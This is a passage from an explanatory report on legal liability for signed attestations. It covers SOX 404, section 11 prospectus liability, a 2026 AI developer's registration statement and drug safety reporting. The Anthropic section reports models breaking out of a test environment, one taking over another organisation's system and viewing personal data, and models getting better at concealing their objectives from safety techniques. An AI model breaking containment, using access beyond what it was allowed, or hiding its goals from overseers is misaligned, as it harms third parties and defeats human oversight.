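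*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), a later paper by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu, examined what happened to such companies afterwards. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results. Of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. When they restated, 314 of those 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak.

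The companies that had given warning generally fared worse. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, and shareholders were 5 to 10% more likely to bring a class action. The companies were also 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. The largest difference was in executive turnover, as they were 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year. These figures adjust for the size and length of the misstatement and for how far the share price fell.

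The three researchers think the reason is that executives who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. This fits the court rulings, since a disclosed weakness is a red flag that the executive has acknowledged in writing. The disclosure may also help the SEC identify the cases it is likely to win.

Alternatively, the silent companies may not have found their weaknesses, in which case they concealed nothing and might deserve milder treatment. Rice and Weber found that companies were more likely to report an existing weakness if their auditors had put in more effort, which suggests that some of the silence came from not looking hard enough. Some companies may not have had any weaknesses, since 211 of the 525 did not acknowledge one even when they restated.

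Other findings suggest that some companies chose not to report. Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed to raise outside money, paid their auditors more for other services, or were larger, even though larger companies can better afford to look for problems. In the later study, companies that had given warning still fared worse than those that had not when the comparison covered only cases with evidence of deliberate misstatement, where ignorance is a less convincing explanation for the failure to warn.

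Companies that did not report their weaknesses were no more likely to be penalized than companies that found and reported theirs. Whether the non-reporting companies hid their weaknesses or failed to find them may therefore not matter much to an officer deciding how hard to look.

The extra penalties might also have had other causes. Rice and Weber found that companies in poor financial health were more likely to report weaknesses, and such companies may be more likely to face lawsuits and dismiss their executives anyway. A board might also reasonably dismiss a chief executive who announced a problem and then failed to fix it. The board would then be punishing the failure rather than the disclosure, but an executive might still conclude that saying nothing is safer.

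The study also leaves out the companies for which candour worked best, those that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate their accounts. The results therefore show that early warning hurt companies whose accounts still turned out to be wrong, but not that it hurt companies on average.

### Who lost their jobs

Section 404's tests may also have protected some chief executives from dismissal. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) compared companies just above the $75 million threshold with companies below it, which were exempt from the auditor's tests. Executives in both groups had to sign. All 84 companies in the main sample had announced a restatement, and the researchers counted how many replaced their chief executives within a year.

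| | Restated before the Act | Restated after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from auditors' tests | 1 of 6 replaced (17%) | 8 of 17 replaced (47%) |
| Not exempt | 6 of 27 replaced (22%) | 8 of 34 replaced (24%) |

Pozner and colleagues report that, after adjusting for other differences between the companies, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executives, and companies subject to the full law became 26% less likely. They argue that being subject to the full law made a company look respectable, so its board felt less need to dismiss anyone, while exempt companies had to find another way to show that they were serious. Neither group became more or less likely to replace its finance chief, who is closer to the accounts. Pozner and colleagues take this as a sign that the dismissals were largely symbolic.

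The evidence for this is thin. The raw share of chief executives replaced at non-exempt companies barely moved, so the reported fall depends on the statistical adjustments. The starting figure for exempt companies rests on six cases. For more than half of the period after the Act, auditors had not yet begun their testing at companies in either group. Pozner and colleagues would reply that passing the law was enough to make companies look respectable, but their earlier study of a broader set of companies found that the Act made chief executives more likely to lose their jobs after a restatement.

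### Evidence that signing brought problems out

Signatures seem to have led some companies to disclose problems. Ge and McVay found 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002, when section 302 took effect, and November 2004. These companies described 493 deficiencies in total, many of which came from a shortage of qualified accounting staff. Before the Act, most companies had to disclose serious control problems publicly only when they changed auditors.

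Auditors had not yet begun compulsory testing, so it cannot directly explain these disclosures. Executives already had to evaluate the controls and report their conclusions. Ge and McVay say the disclosures are not surprising given the criminal penalties for knowingly signing a report that falls short. That is plausible, but their study cannot separate the fear of prison from the new duty to disclose or from companies' preparations for the coming tests. It also cannot show how many companies had weaknesses and did not disclose them, which Rice and Weber measured for later years.

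The two studies also differ on auditors. Ge and McVay found that clients of large audit firms were more likely to disclose weaknesses, and suggested that these firms searched harder because they had more to lose from lawsuits. Rice and Weber found that clients of the largest firms were less likely to disclose them. They advise caution about this result because they studied only companies that restated, and auditors influence which companies restate.

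Share prices sometimes rose when executives certified their companies' accounts. In June 2002, about a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath or explain why they could not. Hirtle (2005), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 companies that own banks. Their shares gained about 0.85% to 1% more than general movements in bank shares would predict, combining the gains on the day each company certified and the day the first two did. The 25 next-largest banking companies, which did not have to certify, had no significant gain.

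Hirtle suggests that certification mattered for banks because their assets are hard for outsiders to value. Earlier studies of all the companies under the order found no significant effect on share prices. More than 95% of the companies with an August deadline certified on time, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicised trouble with their accounts. The gain in banks' share prices shows that investors put some value on the signature. It does not show that executives checked more carefully before signing, because an executive who signed without checking could have benefited in the same way.

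### Keeping the signature and dropping the auditor's tests

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most companies from the auditor's tests. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years would still need them. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, wrote to the SEC that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an auditor's attestation, a cut of 58%. They would include GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, because it has filed reports in its own name for less than five years. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

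Under the SEC's proposal, companies would still have to maintain controls and tell investors how well they work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Executives would also still sign, so the change would leave their personal liability in place but remove the independent check on management's assessment.

GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from the tests. It also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 non-exempt companies. This is only weak evidence that the tests improve controls, because exempt companies are mostly smaller and GAO's sample does not represent public companies as a whole.

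### Losing pay without being at fault

Under section 304 of the Act, an officer can lose money even if she knew nothing about the misconduct that triggers it. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief must repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts, along with any profit from selling its shares in that time. The section does not specify whose misconduct counts, but in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held that the officers must repay even if the misconduct was someone else's.

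Section 304 has no diligence defence, although the SEC may exempt individuals. An officer who investigated carefully must repay as much as one who never asked a question, so not knowing about the misconduct does not protect her pay. This gives her a reason to find errors before the company publishes its accounts, but afterwards she has a reason to resist a restatement, because she keeps the money unless the company restates.

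## Signing a share prospectus

Officers who sign the periodic certificates required by Sarbanes-Oxley are mostly liable for what they knew. But when a company sells shares or bonds to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors recover losses from the people who signed the offering documents without proving that any of them knew of an error.

### Who signs and who is liable

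A company that wants to sell securities to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which tells buyers about the business and its risks. The Securities Act's signing rule, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*, requires the company, its chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and a majority of its board to sign the statement.

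The statute in GovInfo's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets anyone who bought the securities sue if the registration statement was inaccurate when it took effect. Buyers can sue over untrue statements of material fact and over the omission of material facts that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. A buyer cannot sue if the defendants prove that the buyer knew of the error. The possible defendants are the signers, all the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and any expert, such as an auditor, who vouched for part of the document.

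Damages depend on how far the share price has fallen, and cannot exceed the original offering price. Defendants can reduce them by proving that something other than the error caused the fall. Investors cannot sue under section 11 more than three years after the offering, so signers are not liable under it for a danger that becomes known after that.

The company itself cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful or did not know its prospectus was wrong. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described this liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

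Everyone else has the diligence defence. For most of the document, a signer must prove that he investigated reasonably and that he believed, on reasonable grounds, that it was true. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take in managing his own property. For the parts that an expert vouched for, such as audited accounts, a signer need only prove that he did not believe them untrue and had no reasonable ground to. A director who finds a problem in time can also resign and tell the SEC and the company in writing that he will not be responsible for the document.

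Directors have to investigate their company's own account of its safety tests, because it does not count as an expert's section of the prospectus. They would have an easier defence if an outside evaluator vouched for the results as an expert, but the evaluator would then be liable too and might refuse.

### The directors of BarChris

The leading case on how much investigation is enough is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). BarChris Construction, which built bowling alleys, sold $3.5 million of convertible bonds in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy in October 1962. Judge Edward McLean found that the registration statement listed $6.9 million in unfilled orders when the true figure was about $2.4 million. It also omitted that many customers were behind on their payments and that BarChris had begun running bowling alleys itself.

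None of the nine directors proved the diligence defence for the whole document.

| Director | What he knew or did | Why his defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Russo, who ran the company | Dealt with its lenders and talked to customers about late payments | He knew the facts, so he could not have believed the document |
| Vitolo and Pugliese, the founders | Had little education and may not have read the document | A director who signs is liable whether or not he reads or understands what he signs |
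| Kircher, the finance chief | Read the document and knew the facts, but said he had left its contents to the lawyers and auditors | He could not rely on advisers when he knew the facts himself |
| Birnbaum, the in-house lawyer | Had been a director for a month and probably did not know of many of the errors | He investigated nothing, and a lawyer should have known that he had to |
| Auslander, a bank chairman | Had been a director for a month, signed a loose signature page and never saw the final document | He had made only general enquiries about the company, and relied on the word of people he barely knew |
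| Rose, an outside director | Joined the board when Auslander did | He too relied on others and checked nothing |
| Grant, the outside lawyer who drafted the document | Honestly believed it, partly because the officers misled him | He did not check things that he could easily have checked |
| Coleman, a partner in the lead underwriter | Relied on his firm's lawyers, who questioned the managers | Nobody compared the managers' answers with the company's records |

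Grant's case is the most relevant to what companies write down. Kircher told him that nobody had written up the minutes of several executive committee meetings because the business was routine. Grant didn't insist that they be written up, and didn't ask to see Kircher's notes, which recorded a long discussion of customers' late payments. He also accepted the figure for unfilled orders without looking at the contracts. The missing minutes did not help him, because his duty was to find out what had happened at the meetings.

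Several directors escaped liability for errors in the audited 1960 accounts because they had no reason to doubt the auditor, Peat Marwick. Peat Marwick itself was held liable. The man it put in charge was not yet a certified accountant, and he spent about 20 hours reviewing events since the end of the financial year. McLean wrote that he was "too easily satisfied with glib answers to his inquiries".

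Auslander knew almost nothing about the document. His ignorance would have protected him if liability had required knowledge, but he lost under section 11 because of it.

However, the directors of BarChris failed to look at papers that already existed. The officer deciding about a virus test would have to spend three weeks creating new information, and *BarChris* does not settle whether a reasonable investigation goes that far. A court would probably consider whether other developers run the test, how serious the danger is, and whether her engineers had asked for it. She might also be tempted to schedule the test for the week after the registration statement takes effect, so that a bad result would come too late to count as a known fact the statement left out.

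### How often directors pay

Section 11 poses less financial risk to directors in practice than *BarChris* suggests. In a 2006 study, Black, Cheffins and Klausner searched for cases since 1980 in which outside directors of public companies had paid from their own pockets. They found 13, and found that directors with good insurance face little financial risk. The best-known cases followed the collapses of Enron, where ten directors paid a total of $13 million, and WorldCom, where twelve paid about $24.75 million. Both suits included section 11 claims.

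The SEC holds that a company should not reimburse its directors for liability under the Securities Act, because this would defeat the Act's purpose. Insurers can still pay, and most cases settle. An outside director therefore has less to fear from a cursory investigation than the law implies, though the same may not be true of officers who sign.

### When an honest opinion misleads

A signer can avoid some false statements of fact by stating opinions instead. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes, and its registration statement said it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers. Investors argued that the statement was untrue regardless of what Omnicare believed.

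Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, disagreed. A sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact. For example, "Our televisions have the best picture because we use a patented technology" contains a false fact if there is no patent.

An opinion can also mislead readers about its basis. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Readers of a formal filing would expect it to have consulted one, so the company would have to disclose that it hadn't. But it does not have to disclose every doubt. If one junior lawyer had misgivings and six senior colleagues approved, leaving out the misgivings would not necessarily mislead anyone.

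Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with much of the ruling but objected that investors could now attack any sincere opinion by arguing that the investigation behind it was objectively inadequate, even if the company had thought it adequate. That makes Kagan's test attractive for safety attestations, because under Scalia's approach a developer that sincerely thought an afternoon of testing was enough could say, without liability, that it believed its model was safe.

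### Two sentences about a model

Suppose a developer's prospectus included "we believe the model is safe" or "our tests found no dangerous capability". The first is an opinion, while the second is mostly a statement of fact, though deciding what counts as dangerous takes some judgement. The table applies *Omnicare* and section 11's rule on omissions to each.

| What happened | "We believe the model is safe" | "Our tests found no dangerous capability" |
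|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders privately think the model is unsafe | False | Accurate if the tests found nothing, but possibly misleading |
| Nobody ran the virus test, and the filing doesn't mention this | Misleading if investors would expect a developer to run it before saying this | Literally true, but misleading if readers would assume that the tests covered viruses |
| Engineers ran the test and got a bad result, but never told the officer | Probably misleading, because the company had the result | False |
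| One junior engineer doubts a clean result that senior colleagues accept | Probably not misleading | True |

If the result never reached the officer, the company is liable for the second sentence without further proof of fault. The officer has to prove that she investigated reasonably, which would be very difficult if she hadn't asked the engineers for their results. Literal truth was a defense for the company president in *Bronston*, but it is not enough under section 11 if the omission makes the statement misleading.

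The developer can make either sentence safe to sign without running the virus test, by adding that its tests did not cover viruses. *Omnicare* therefore creates more liability for hiding gaps in testing than for having them. The developer might still prefer to run the test, because investors could react badly to the admission, but it could also delete the original sentence.

Investors may also have trouble using the ruling. Kagan required them to identify particular facts about the inquiry that the company did or did not make, which she called "no small task", and they have to do this before they can demand internal documents. A developer that publishes a detailed list of its tests makes gaps easier to find, but the same list may show that it didn't hide them. A defendant could also argue that "safe" is too vague for any investor to have relied on, as courts often accept about general praise.

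### What warnings protect

Companies also hedge by surrounding their claims with warnings. Since 1995, American securities law has included a safe harbour for forecasts and other forward-looking statements. It protects a company from liability in private lawsuits if the company labels its forecast as a forecast and includes "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Several appeals courts have read this to protect even a company that knew its forecast was false.

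The safe harbour would cover "we expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models" but not "our tests found no dangerous capability", because the second statement describes the past. Congress also excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time and investors have little history to judge it by. Warnings still help in such offerings, because courts had already accepted that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

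A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on this theory. The company had discovered a bug that had exposed users' data, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A developer that runs more tests therefore can't tell investors that the problems it finds only "may" or "could" occur.

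Prospectuses must include a section on risk factors, and lawyers have an obvious reason to make it long. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary whenever the section exceeds 15 pages, and told companies to move generic risks to the end.

Risk-factor sections are informative on average, and much of the information seems to come from their specific parts. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies disclose more risks, that companies write most about the kinds of risk they actually face, and that share prices reflect the information. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that markets react more strongly when companies give specifics such as names, places and amounts.

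Hanley and Hoberg's *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010) separates standard wording, which resembles that in other companies' prospectuses, from wording specific to the company. Initial public offerings tended to be priced more accurately when the prospectus had more specific wording, and less accurately when it had more standard wording. Hanley and Hoberg treat specific wording as a sign that the company and its bankers investigated more before the sale. In *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (2012), they found that stronger disclosure helped protect companies against lawsuits.

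That suggests a company protects itself better by investigating and being specific than by copying boilerplate warnings. But the studies measure wording and prices, and mostly concern commercial and financial risks. They cannot show whether a company ran a test because of section 11.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026. The first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy. The company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the SEC declared the registration statement effective the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). Section 11 applies to the final version, which may differ from the October wording quoted here. The offering was 1.127 billion shares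 at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), or about $93.5 billion.

The October filing's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some of this text states facts that a court could check against logs and emails, and *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes several. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. An error during testing with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet, which allowed four models to break out and reach real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data.

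Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight. Like "our tests found no dangerous capability", this statement is true if the investigators found nothing, but whether it could mislead depends on how they searched, for example whether they read the complete logs or a sample.

Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Signers run little risk in reporting such a danger, since investors sue over bad news they weren't told. The statement would also be hard to prove false, because it gives no measure of how much the models help. Anthropic likewise covered both past and possible future failures of its safeguards, writing that they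 "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Other passages are warnings. Anthropic said that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning could mislead if that ability had already declined significantly by 18 November. A developer could discover such a decline only by checking how well its own tests work. One that had never checked could write "may" in good faith, but its directors would then have to defend not having checked.

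Anthropic also states some opinions plainly in the filing, such as its belief that AI is among "the most consequential technologies in human history". It is more guarded about human extinction, writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it plays down the danger considerably.

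The passive wording has a legal advantage because it is a true statement about what people have said and doesn't commit the signers to a view of how likely extinction is. According to Nolan, chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the odds of extinction above 10%. If the prospectus had said "we believe the risk is low", investors could have cited such estimates as evidence that the company's leaders did not believe it, or had left out important facts about the basis for that belief. But Amodei's estimate was already public, and buyers who knew of it would have difficulty claiming that the filing misled them about his view.

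Anthropic is less guarded in the safety judgements it publishes elsewhere. In a risk report on its model Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Section 11 covers such a statement only if the company makes it part of a registration statement, though ordinary fraud law might apply either way.

According to Almazora, Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity evaluations after the breakouts. The breakouts are enough to explain the suspension, and nothing suggests that fear of liability played a part. But the company now has less evidence for any later claim about its models' hacking abilities. If the suspension is material, section 11 requires Anthropic to disclose it to investors, but not to resume the tests.

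## Drug safety reports: late, missing and too many

A drug company must keep reporting harm for as long as it sells the drug, whereas a share prospectus has to be accurate on the day it takes effect. Trials before approval usually involve at most a few thousand people, too few to reveal a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore rely on reports from doctors and patients once a drug is widely used. Most of these reports go to the manufacturer first, so for a time it may be the only one that can act on them.

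### What the company must report

The American rule, in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event, meaning harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The company must report serious and unexpected events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. The company reports other events every quarter for three years after approval, and then once a year.

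This is mainly a duty to report, with a limited duty to investigate. The company must review everything it receives, including unpublished papers, and investigate each event it reports under the 15-day rule. If it cannot learn more, it must record its attempts. It must also keep its raw data and letters about adverse events for 10 years. But the rule does not require it to run a new study or ask patients how they are. If it does run a study, it has to send 15-day reports of adverse events in that study only when it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused them.

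Under the rule, a report is also not an admission that the drug caused harm. That removes one reason to withhold a report, though a cluster of reports can still lead to a new warning on the label.

### Europe's qualified person

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company that sells a drug to always have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" (the monitoring of drugs for harm). This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's monitoring system. The company gives regulators the person's name and contact details. It must also audit the system regularly and note the main findings in a file that regulators can ask to see. The company may remove the note once it has fixed the problems, which gives it a reason to fix them.

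The Directive requires member states to penalise companies that neglect these duties, but lets them decide whether to penalise the qualified person. Britain kept the role after leaving the EU, and *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* (2012) now let the qualified person live in Britain or the EU. The version Parliament received in 2012 made it a crime to give the regulator required safety information that was false or misleading in an important respect. The maximum penalty was two years in prison, and the wording of the offence did not mention knowledge or intent. The qualified person could therefore go to prison for supplying such information, as could any colleague. A company that failed to appoint a qualified person faced only a fine.

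The appointment may matter more than the penalty. A qualified person would find it hard to argue that nobody told her about a problem, as would an executive who certifies her company's internal controls.

### Executives who did not know

The United States has a harsher rule for executives. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to fail to file a required safety report, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone knew about the failure. Under the Park doctrine, they can also convict an executive who took no part in the failure.

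The doctrine takes its name from John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Chief Justice Warren Burger read the Act as imposing a duty to seek out violations as well as remedy them.

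A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a repeat offence or one committed with intent to deceive carries up to three. Under the Park doctrine, an executive cannot plead ignorance of what is in the company's files, so he gains nothing by staying out of touch with the staff who handle safety reports. But the company breaks the 15-day rule only if it has received information and failed to pass it on, so the doctrine does not make him liable under that rule for a danger that the company never looked for.

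Prosecutors have occasionally charged individuals over drug safety. In 1985 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that included failing to tell the FDA about deaths and illnesses among users of Oraflex, an arthritis drug, and paid $25,000. Its former chief medical officer, William Shedden, pleaded no contest and paid $15,000. The best-known modern case concerned marketing. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers without admitting that they had known of the company's misleading claims. They paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though a court later told the government to justify the length of the ban. Being barred can end a career in the industry, and insurance cannot restore it. Such cases are too rare to show whether the responsible-officer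 doctrine makes companies report faster.

### Late reports

Companies miss the 15-day deadline fairly often. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. About 10% were late. Almost 40,000 took longer than six months, according to *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015).

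Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports:

| Time the company took | Reports involving a death | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | Almost 6% | 4% |

One would expect this if companies delayed the reports that could hurt them most. But a death may take longer to investigate, and a Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive warned against putting speed before accuracy. Marinovic and his co-authors see no practical reason for delays of several months, because the FDA wants the raw information and does not ask the company to decide whether the drug was to blame. The company can also send further details later. This answers the objection well for the longest delays, but less well for a report that was a week late.

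The true share of late reports may be higher, because companies supply the dates. A company can avoid the deadline by recording a later date of receipt or by classifying an event as not serious, and the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. Marinovic thinks either the deadline is unreasonable or enforcement is weak. The FDA can fine companies that report late and, in extreme cases, withdraw a drug's approval, but the Star Tribune describes such action as rare.

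Makers of medical devices, who generally have 30 days to report, do no better. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers reports sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. Of the more than 4.4 million reports, 13.6% were late, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. More than two-thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, puts the share at nearly 30% when reports with missing or invalid dates are included. A missing date may be carelessness, but it also prevents the regulator from showing that the report was late.

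Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. All manufacturers face the same penalties, so delays caused by fear of the law would probably be spread more evenly. The concentration suggests that much of the delay comes from how particular companies handle their reports.

### Too many reports

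While a drug is still in trials, companies tend to make the opposite mistake and send too many reports. The company running a trial, called the sponsor, must warn the FDA and participating doctors about possible dangers. The rule for investigational new drugs (INDs), set out in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, differs from the one that applies after approval.

| | During trials | After approval |
|---|---|---|
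| Events that need a quick report | Serious and unexpected, with evidence that the drug caused them | Serious and unexpected, whatever caused them |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the sponsor decides that the event qualifies | 15 days after the company receives the information |

The FDA added the requirement for evidence to the rule in 2010 to reduce the number of useless reports. A single case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, as certain severe skin reactions are. If the event is common among the patients being treated even without the drug, the sponsor has to compare how often it occurs in people who took the drug and people who did not.

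The change did not work, at least in cancer trials. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reported in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016) that the agency's cancer office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. The number per drug under investigation rose slightly after the new rule. Only 22 of 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 were informative. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) states that 54% of these reports described side effects the sponsor had already listed as expected. Only 38 met all the criteria, and 16 of those described events anticipated in the trial.

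Over-reporting can hide real dangers. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

Sponsors send unnecessary reports partly because they fear blame. CTTI (2016), a research partnership that the FDA helps to fund, surveyed 28 sponsors and 201 staff at trial sites, and interviewed 20 people. Sponsors worried that sending fewer reports would bring inspections or audits. They also worried that if a doctor blamed the drug for an event and the sponsor disagreed and didn't report it, a lawyer could accuse the sponsor in court of hiding it. An unnecessary report carries much less risk for the sponsor, and other people have to spend the time reading it. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* found that British trial staff similarly feared others would judge their decisions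 inadequate.

Fear is only one cause of over-reporting. Countries have different rules, and a sponsor running an international trial may find it easiest to send every report to every country. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, accepted that anxiety played a part but thought the main problem was that safety analysis is difficult, according to WCG's *The Challenge of Overreporting* (2022). Steven Beales of WCG, a company that sells reporting systems to sponsors, put more weight on fear.

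Two companies in CTTI's project support Temple's view. One cut its reports by more than 90% within six weeks, and the other by 50 to 80%. They hired more doctors to review events, trained them to judge causes and had them write down their reasons. The law had not changed, so a well-staffed company can evidently overcome the fear of penalties. However, CTTI selected these companies as examples of good practice, and smaller sponsors may not be able to afford the same staff. The companies also treated events with "insufficient information" as unrelated to the drug. This removes many useless reports, but it also means that a sponsor can have fewer events to report if it learns less about them.

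In 2021 Beales said that the number of reports was still rising each year, although people had expected the 2010 rule to cut it by 90%. The FDA issued new guidance in December 2025, again partly to reduce over-reporting, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025). RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, notes that the final version makes it easier for sponsors to analyse safety data without revealing which patients received the drug. It is too early to tell whether the guidance has worked.

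Companies may send too many reports during trials and delay them after approval because a failure to report is easier to detect during a trial. The doctor who treated the patient has a record of the event and can see whether the sponsor reported it. After approval, the patient who telephoned the company may be the only other person who knows about the complaint. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the economic argument that how well a penalty deters depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty.

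### Roche and GlaxoSmithKline

In 2012 British inspectors found that the Swiss company Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through an American patient support programme without assessing whether they described side effects. The reports included 15,161 deaths, many of which may have resulted from the patients' illnesses. Roche said the failure was unintentional. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, opened proceedings that could have led to a fine of up to 5% of the company's EU sales. In 2013 the agency concluded that the missing assessments did not change its view of the medicines' benefits and risks.

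Nobody at Roche could have known what the reports showed as a whole, because nobody had analysed them. This would have been a good defence under a law that punished only knowing concealment, but the drug-monitoring rules made failing to assess the reports a violation in itself. However, Roche had the reports only because it ran a programme that kept in touch with patients. A company without such a programme would have received far fewer reports, and inspectors could not have discovered that it had failed to assess reports it never received.

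In 2012 the British company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia between 2001 and 2007. The data came from studies it had already carried out, including two undertaken because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. The fine for this failure was about $243 million, according to *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*. It was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs and conduct. Prosecutors charged no individuals in the settlement. Avandia's sales during the years the settlement covered were about $10.4 billion, so the fine was a little over 2% of sales.

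Outsiders helped expose the problem. GlaxoSmithKline had begun publishing summaries of its trials online after settling a lawsuit over its antidepressant Paxil. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 Avandia trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients taking the drug. The FDA heavily restricted Avandia in 2010. Andrews recounts that it removed the restrictions in 2013 after concluding that the drug did not raise the risk after all. A company can lose most of a drug's market over a warning sign that later turns out to be wrong, which gives even an honest company a reason to fear ambiguous results.

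Other companies have withheld evidence of harm. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. It also describes a 1993 company report on gadodiamide, a dye used in medical scans, which recorded widespread scarring in mice. Lawyers discovered the report in 2010. These cases show that penalties have not stopped concealment, but not how much they have reduced it.

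### Publishing trial results

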